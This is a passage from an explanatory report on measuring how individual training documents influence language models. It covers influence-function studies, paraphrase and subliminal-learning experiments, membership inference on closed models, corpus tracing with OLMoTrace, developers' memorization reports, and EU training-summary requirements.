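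### Facts and procedures

Arithmetic lets researchers separate a method from the words and numbers of a particular example. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) compared how two models answer factual and mathematical questions. The models, both from Cohere, had 7 and 35 billion parameters and the same training data. The researchers gave each model 40 factual queries and 40 reasoning queries, such as finding the slope of a line between two points. They used EK-FAC to estimate the influence of 5 million training documents, about 2.5 billion tokens.

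| | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual queries with the answer in the top 500 documents | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning queries with the answer in the top 500 documents | 7.4% | 0% |
| Slope queries with a method for finding slopes in the top 100 documents | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

For reasoning queries, the influential documents often explained or applied a method without containing the answer. One was a JavaScript function that calculates the equation of a line, and another was a multiple-choice question about the slope formula. Documents that influenced one slope query also tended to influence slope queries with different numbers. This correlation mostly disappeared for control queries that looked similar but required no reasoning, so similar formatting explains only part of it.

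The documents that influenced factual answers were more specific to each question. Some stated the answer in another language, such as Spanish or Portuguese, which is further evidence that a document can influence an answer without sharing sentences with it.

These results don't clearly show an effect of model size. The larger model's factual questions were more obscure, which could explain the fall from 55 to 30 percent. Both models answered the same slope queries, but the difference between 16 and 20 is small enough to be chance. Per unit of information in the answer, single documents mattered less for reasoning than for facts, and this difference was larger in the 35-billion-parameter model, which is a better sign of a size effect. This pattern remained when Ruis and colleagues compared only the queries both models had answered.

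The researchers searched only a sample of the training data, so they could have missed rare documents that contain the answers to the reasoning queries, though they consider this unlikely. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic queries, they found documents with answers to individual steps, but these documents did not rank in the top 500. They also tested the method by removing documents from a 7-billion-parameter model's fine-tuning data and retraining the model. Accuracy fell more when they removed influential documents than when they removed random ones. This supports the influence scores for fine-tuning, but the main results concern the original training, which they could not repeat.

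A model's recall of a fact can also depend on training text that doesn't state it. Chang and colleagues identified influential passages, some of which made a common name more likely or taught the model what kind of answer a question takes. So influence without shared wording can come from these general associations as well as from learning the fact itself.

### Training on altered and paraphrased text

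Experiments that change the training data avoid the uncertainty of influence estimates. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on books containing artificial 100-token passages. Each passage appeared once in its original form and nine more times with some tokens replaced. They then tested how well a membership inference attack could detect the original.

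| What the model trained on | AUC for the original passage |
|---|---|
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |
| One original and nine versions with 4 tokens replaced | 0.87 |
| One original and nine versions with 32 tokens replaced | 0.68 |
| One original only | 0.59 |

Versions with 4 replaced tokens raised the AUC about 90 percent as much as exact copies did, and versions with 32 replaced tokens raised it about 30 percent as much. Replacing tokens with plausible alternatives preserved more memorization than replacing them with random ones, so meaning may play some part. But all the versions shared most of their tokens with the original, so the experiment mainly shows influence through overlapping wording.

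The Hubble models provide a test with real paraphrases. Wei and colleagues trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens that included reworded biographies of invented people. They replaced the exact copies of each biography in the original experiment with the same number of different paraphrases, for example 16 paraphrases instead of 16 copies. A program checked that each paraphrase still contained all the person's details.

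When a question gave the rest of the biography and asked for one missing detail, the 8-billion-parameter model chose correctly 100 percent of the time after training on exact copies and 89 percent of the time after training on paraphrases. But when the question gave only the person's name, the model did better after training on paraphrases, at least for biographies with many repetitions. Varied wording seems to have helped it connect each detail to the person instead of to the surrounding sentences.

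The smaller, 1-billion-parameter model, by contrast, could not generate the missing details after training on paraphrases. This difference fits the conjecture, but the experiment had only one training run for each size, and the names, dates and email addresses were the same in every paraphrase. It also tested the combined effect of many paraphrases rather than the influence of one document.

Both models scored no better than guessing on questions from MMLU, the general-knowledge test, after training on paraphrases of those questions. The original Hubble models had similar trouble with WinoGrande, the pronoun test. When they saw a question in training as multiple choice and were tested on it as a sentence with a blank, more copies in the training data could even reduce accuracy. The models had apparently learned something tied to the format they had seen.

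In a test with conversations, the training data included chats by users with assigned personalities, but not the descriptions of those personalities. Given a username, the models could barely choose the right description from ten. Given a description, the 8-billion-parameter model chose the right username 34 percent of the time for chats with 64 copies in the training data, compared with 10 percent by guessing. Information can pass from a chat to a differently worded description, but the test result depends heavily on how the question is asked.

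### Influence without any apparent shared meaning

Fine-tuning can also transmit a preference through text that seems unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes this effect, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 as *subliminal learning*. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue sequences of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers and separators, then fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student becomes more likely to answer "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

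Nief and colleagues investigated when this happens in open-weight models. The students trained with LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights $W_0$ unchanged and learns a small addition:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

The matrix $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows, so the *rank* $r$ limits how complex the change can be, while $\alpha$ scales its size. The transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen student mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of answers before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning with a teacher with a strong preference for wolves, it mentioned them in 1.0 percent of answers at rank 2, 50.4 percent at rank 32 and 10.3 percent at rank 512.

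The effect also depended on the system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation. Fine-tuning used Qwen's default system prompt. When the test omitted it, the rank-32 student mentioned wolves in only 12.9 percent of answers. Nief and colleagues found the effect in Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.1, and preferences for some animals did not transfer at all.

These conditions make subliminal learning weak evidence for the conjecture. The number sequences have no obvious connection in meaning to a love of wolves, and the experiments measured the combined effect of 10,000 examples. Ordinary pretraining also changes all the weights, and the effect disappeared in the setting that did this. But subliminal learning does show that influence without shared wording need not come from shared meaning. A test of the conjecture therefore needs control texts that are unrelated in meaning, even when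 the texts being compared share no words.

### A retraining test at larger scale

No published study appears to have measured influence between individual paraphrased documents with IN and OUT models of several sizes. Doing this for a frontier model would cost as much as the random-subset studies priced earlier, or more if the influences are as weak as estimated.

Measuring the average effect would cost far less. Suppose researchers prepare 10,000 pairs of texts with the same meaning but different wording. They insert one text from each of 5,000 randomly chosen pairs into the training data, then compare the model's loss on the other text of each pair. With a second model trained without these texts as the baseline, and the illustrative spread of 0.05 used earlier, the standard error would be

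$$0.05 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{5{,}000} + \frac{1}{5{,}000}} = 0.001.$$

In the larger Hubble model trained on 500 billion tokens, one copy of a passage from a little-read book lowered the loss on that passage by about 0.14 standard deviations, or 0.056 if the standard deviation is 0.4, as in the earlier example. If a tenth of this effect carried over to a paraphrase, the loss on the paraphrase would fall by 0.0056, which is more than five standard errors.

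At the prices used earlier, the two training runs would cost about $110,000 for a model of Hubble's size and $1.4 million for one of GPT-3's. Repeating the experiment at several model sizes would show whether the share carried over grows with model size. Adding control texts with the same names but different facts would help separate the effect of meaning from that of wording without more training runs.

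## What can be measured on models whose training data are closed?

Only the developer of a commercial model can insert texts into its training run. Outside researchers can often only send a prompt and read the answer. The table lists what researchers can measure at each level of access. Each level also allows the measures in the rows above it.

| Access | Measures available | Causal claim they support |
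|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Recitation of known texts; sometimes the probability of a given text | The model learned a long, distinctive passage from one or more copies in its training data |
| Weights (the model's parameters) | Exact probabilities; gradients; the effect of further training | Adding a text to the finished model would change its predictions by an estimated amount |
| Weights and corpus | Duplication counts; searches for matching text; membership tests with comparable controls; influence scores for actual training documents | A document probably contributed to an output; with checkpoints and the order of the data, also the average effect of training on a group of texts |
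| Control of training | Inserted texts; IN and OUT models; formal limits on the effect of any one example | Including a document changed the model's predictions by a measured amount |

LiRA needs the last level because the attacker trains reference models. Cooper and colleagues needed only Llama's parameters and copies of the books to compute how likely the model was to reproduce them verbatim.

### Why outputs alone give no OUT model

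An outsider who queries a commercial model has one model and usually doesn't know whether it is an IN or an OUT model for a given text. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, explain why this makes it so hard to prove that a developer used a text $x$. Suppose the outsider treats a loss below some threshold $\tau$ as proof. The probability of a false accusation is

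$$\text{FPR} = \Pr_{f \sim \text{Train}(D \setminus x)}\big[L(f, x) < \tau\big],$$

where $D \setminus x$ is the developer's corpus without $x$, and $L(f, x)$ is the loss on $x$ of a model $f$ trained on that corpus. Estimating this probability takes a set of OUT models, which an outsider can't train without the developer's corpus.

Testing one model on many other texts doesn't solve the problem. Suppose half of all models trained without $x$ still have a low loss on it, perhaps because it is easy to predict, but no model has a low loss on any of the comparison texts. The false-alarm rate measured on the comparison texts would then be zero, although the true rate for $x$ is 50 percent.

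A newspaper might instead compare its published article with an unpublished draft. But other sites may quote the published article, and the model can learn the wording from them even if the developer excluded the newspaper's own page.

Famous texts are especially hard to trace to a source because they exist in many copies. No single copy has a measurable influence, as with the MIT licence that GPT-2 recited, and the recitation looks the same whichever copies the developer trained on.

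It is also difficult to explain why one closed model recites more than another. *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) tested two versions each of GPT-3 and Google's PaLM by giving them the beginnings of famous speeches, novels, songs and licences. The 540-billion-parameter PaLM reproduced much more than the 62-billion-parameter version. The two GPT-3 versions also differed considerably, although they were reportedly the same size. The researchers suggested that training data and methods matter too, but they could not check this without access to GPT-3's training data.

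*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models and found that the amount of book text recovered varied widely, though most experiments recovered little. A low figure may mean that a model has memorized little of a book, or only that the service withholds text the model has memorized.

Authors can create a proper control group if they act before publishing. Zhang, Das and colleagues suggest adding a randomly chosen identifier, such as a nine-digit number, to a text. The author later ranks the model's loss on the true identifier among its losses on the other numbers that could have been chosen. If the model never trained on the identifier, every rank is equally likely, so

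$$\text{FPR} \le \frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|},$$

where $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of possible identifiers and the author claims proof only if the true one has one of the $k$ lowest losses. Against 9,999 randomly chosen alternatives, the true identifier would come first by chance only once in 10,000 times.

In this test, the unused identifiers replace OUT models. A positive result is strong evidence that the model trained on text containing the identifier, though that text could be a copy on another site. The test also requires an interface that returns the model's probability for any text the user chooses.

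### Texts from before and after the training cutoff

A model's *training cutoff* is the date after which its training data contain no new text. Researchers who test membership inference on closed models often use texts from before the cutoff as members and texts from after it as non-members, because the model can't have trained on the later ones. But the two sets differ in subject, vocabulary and style, so an attack may only be detecting when a text was written.

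*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) demonstrated this with simple classifiers that never query the model. Most of them only check which words a text contains. WikiMIA, a standard test set, compares Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 with pages from after 2023. BookMIA compares books that GPT-3 has memorized with books first published in 2023 or later.

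| Test set | Measure | Best published attack | Classifier that never queries the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members found at a 5% false-alarm rate | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Scientific preprints from before and just after a cutoff | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |

The classifiers beat the published attacks on all eight test sets that Das and colleagues examined, so results on these test sets can't show whether the attacks detected anything about membership. Duan and colleagues found that attacks generally appeared to improve as the non-members came from later months. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) likewise concluded that attacks which had done well on WikiMIA were distinguishing texts by period, not by membership.

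Choosing texts from just before and just after the cutoff reduces the difference but doesn't remove it. Das and colleagues found that preprints from March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or a marker from a conference submission template.

Researchers can build a fairer test when the corpus is public. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) built one for OLMo 2, using the training data published by its developer, the Allen Institute for AI. They excluded any non-member that shared 20 percent or more of its 13-token sequences with the corpus. They then chose members with a similar mix of words and, where possible, similar dates and quality. A classifier using only the words could no longer separate the two sets. Its AUC was between 0.48 and 0.52 for every kind of text.

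On these matched texts, the best of 18 attacks had an average AUC of 0.68. The average for the better attacks that need no labelled examples rose from 0.61 on the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.68 at 13 billion, but only to 0.69 at 32 billion. The kind of text mattered more than model size, as these attacks averaged 0.90 on one set of worked solutions to school mathematics problems and 0.57 on mathematical web pages. Repetition doesn't explain this gap, since the model saw each worked solution only 1.25 times on average.

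Shi and colleagues also repeated the test with members chosen at random instead of matched. On the mathematical web pages, the AUC rose by 0.29 for an attack based on the model's loss and fell by 0.31 for a similar attack that adjusts the loss for how compressible the text is. With a closed corpus, a researcher therefore can't assume that a mismatch makes an attack look better than it is, and can't correct the result by a fixed amount.

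### Searching an open corpus

With a public corpus, a researcher can also look for the source of a model's wording. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tool that compares an OLMo model's answer with all of its training data. For the largest model, this is 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool works in five steps:

1. Find every stretch of the answer that occurs word for word in the training data and isn't part of a longer match. A stretch can't run past the end of a sentence or line.
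2. Multiply together the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch, and keep the stretches with the lowest products. These tend to be long or to contain rare words. An answer of 450 tokens keeps 23 stretches.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents containing each stretch, choosing ten at random if there are more.
4. Merge overlapping stretches, and merge excerpts from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how many words they share with the prompt and the whole answer, using BM25.

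The first step would be far too slow if the tool had to read the whole corpus for every answer. It instead uses a *suffix array*, an alphabetical index of the text starting from every position in the corpus. As an invented example, suppose the corpus is "the cat sat on the rug". The index is then:

- cat sat on the rug
- on the rug
- rug
- sat on the rug
- the cat sat on the rug
- the rug

To look up "sat on the sofa", the tool finds where the phrase would go in this list, just after "sat on the rug". The longest match must be with one of the two neighbouring entries, and here it is "sat on the". Each comparison halves the part of the index left to search, so a corpus of 4.6 trillion tokens in a single index needs about 42 comparisons. In tests on 98 conversations, finding the matches and retrieving the documents averaged 4.46 seconds per answer.

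Liu and colleagues warn users against concluding that the retrieved documents affected the answer. In one of their examples, the model correctly calculates that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten, and the same line of working appears in its training data. The model may have memorized that line or learned the method from thousands of other calculations. Finding out whether the document made a difference would require the OUT models for that document.

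OLMoTrace can also miss a source whose wording has changed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a test on code in which researchers had renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did better than a competing method on 7-token excerpts but much worse on excerpts longer than 15 tokens. Longer excerpts contain more renamed items, which break the match into short pieces that many programs share.

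Corpus search is still useful for planning experiments. It can count the copies of a passage and identify a block of documents to remove before retraining.

### What developers report about memorization

Developers can test their models for recitation of training data without publishing that data. For *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google sampled more than 700,000 training documents, gave its models 50 tokens from each and checked whether they produced the next 50. It counted a continuation as approximately memorized if its edit distance from the original was at most 10 percent. The Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 models memorized much less than Google's earlier models. Google presents the rates on a logarithmic chart, so readers can compare models but can't read off exact values.

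Google ran the same kind of test on its open-weight Gemma 3 models (*Gemma 3 Technical Report*, 2025). The models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters had nearly the same memorization rate, while the 1-billion-parameter model memorized less. In Pythia, by contrast, memorization kept rising up to 12 billion parameters. The Gemma 3 results are plotted on a logarithmic scale, which can make a sizeable difference look small.

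Approximate matches were about 24 times as common as exact ones in Gemma 3, compared with about 1.5 times in the first Gemma models. Counting only exact matches would therefore exaggerate the improvement. An automated tool found no personal information in the text that the Gemma 3 or newer Gemini models had memorized. This result is more reassuring because the tool tends to flag too much, but it applies only to the sampled documents.

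These rates are hard to compare across developers because they depend on how much of the test text was in each model's training data, as the evaluation in *Gemma* (2024) illustrates. They also depend on how many samples come from code, web pages and other sources. The tests measure recitation and do not estimate counterfactual memorization.

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a Google model with a formal limit on counterfactual memorization. Google trained it with *differential privacy*, which adds noise during training to limit the effect of any one example. In the standard definition, a training algorithm $A$ must satisfy

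$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D \setminus x) \in S] + \delta$$

for every example $x$ and every set $S$ of possible models. The same limit applies when $x$ is added instead of removed. Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ give stronger protection. For a measure that runs from 0 to 1, such as per-token accuracy, it follows that

$$\mathrm{mem}(x) \le (e^{\varepsilon} - 1)\,\overline{M}_{\text{out}} + \delta,$$

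where $\overline{M}_{\text{out}}$ is the average accuracy of the OUT models on $x$. With an illustrative $\varepsilon$ of 0.5, a negligible $\delta$ and an OUT accuracy of 0.32, the score can't exceed 0.21. The limit applies to one training example at a time, so it is weaker for a text that occurs in several.

Google tested VaultGemma, which was trained with differential privacy, on about a million training samples and detected no memorization. If the samples were independent, this would put the memorization rate below about 3 per million with 95 percent confidence. Every earlier Gemma model had a detectable rate, including Gemma 2, whose design and training recipe VaultGemma otherwise shares. Ippolito and colleagues noted in 2022 that differential privacy made language models worse and that no leading model used it.

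### What the EU's summaries require

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. They must use the template in the AI Office's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the aim as transparency and helping people exercise their rights, especially under copyright and data protection law. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. The template requires less detail about licensed data, according to *Just in time EU AI Office publishes template* by the law firm Slaughter and May.

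The template used in Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for the Gemini 3 Pro family has fields for public datasets, licensed and other private data, crawled websites, user data and synthetic data, and for the handling of copyright and illegal content. It has no field for memorization rates or duplication counts.

The template offers three ranges for the amount of text: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. The middle range spans a factor of 10,000 and the top one has no upper limit, so a reader can't calculate the number of training tokens per parameter. The template also asks for the most relevant domain names, but Google gave categories instead, such as educational and government websites.

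This is typical, according to *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin. The lab found that most developers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without giving the version. None listed the websites they had crawled. Without the version, an outsider can't check whether a particular page could have been in the training data.

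AI Accountability Lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since grown to 80 summaries, with another 46 models that appear to need one. The lab grades the summaries for usefulness from A+ to F. Those for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 received a D+, while the one for the fully open Apertus received an A+.

### Who could run the missing experiments?

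The developer of a closed model could let an outside auditor write texts and choose at random which ones to insert into a planned training run. The developer would then report the finished model's loss on all the texts, inserted or not, without having to reveal the rest of its corpus. The auditor would need some way to verify that the developer had inserted the right texts and reported the losses honestly.

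The groups behind OLMo, Apertus and Hubble could run the paraphrase experiment themselves because they control both the corpus and the training. The Apertus group has already trained a 70-billion-parameter model on data with inserted texts, so the main obstacle to adding paraphrases and control texts is the cost of another training run. Other researchers could continue training from a published checkpoint, but this would measure only the effect of text added late in training.

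Outsiders could also run a limited experiment on a closed model by writing many similar texts and publishing a random half online before the developer collects its data. Comparing the model's losses on the two halves would estimate the average effect of publishing a text, including the effect of any copies other people make. Not every page would reach the corpus, which would weaken the measured effect. With the earlier illustrative values of 0.05 for the effect of one copy and 0.4 for the spread between texts, detecting the effect at three standard errors would require about 1,150 texts in each half if the developer used every page, or about 10,400 if it used only a third.
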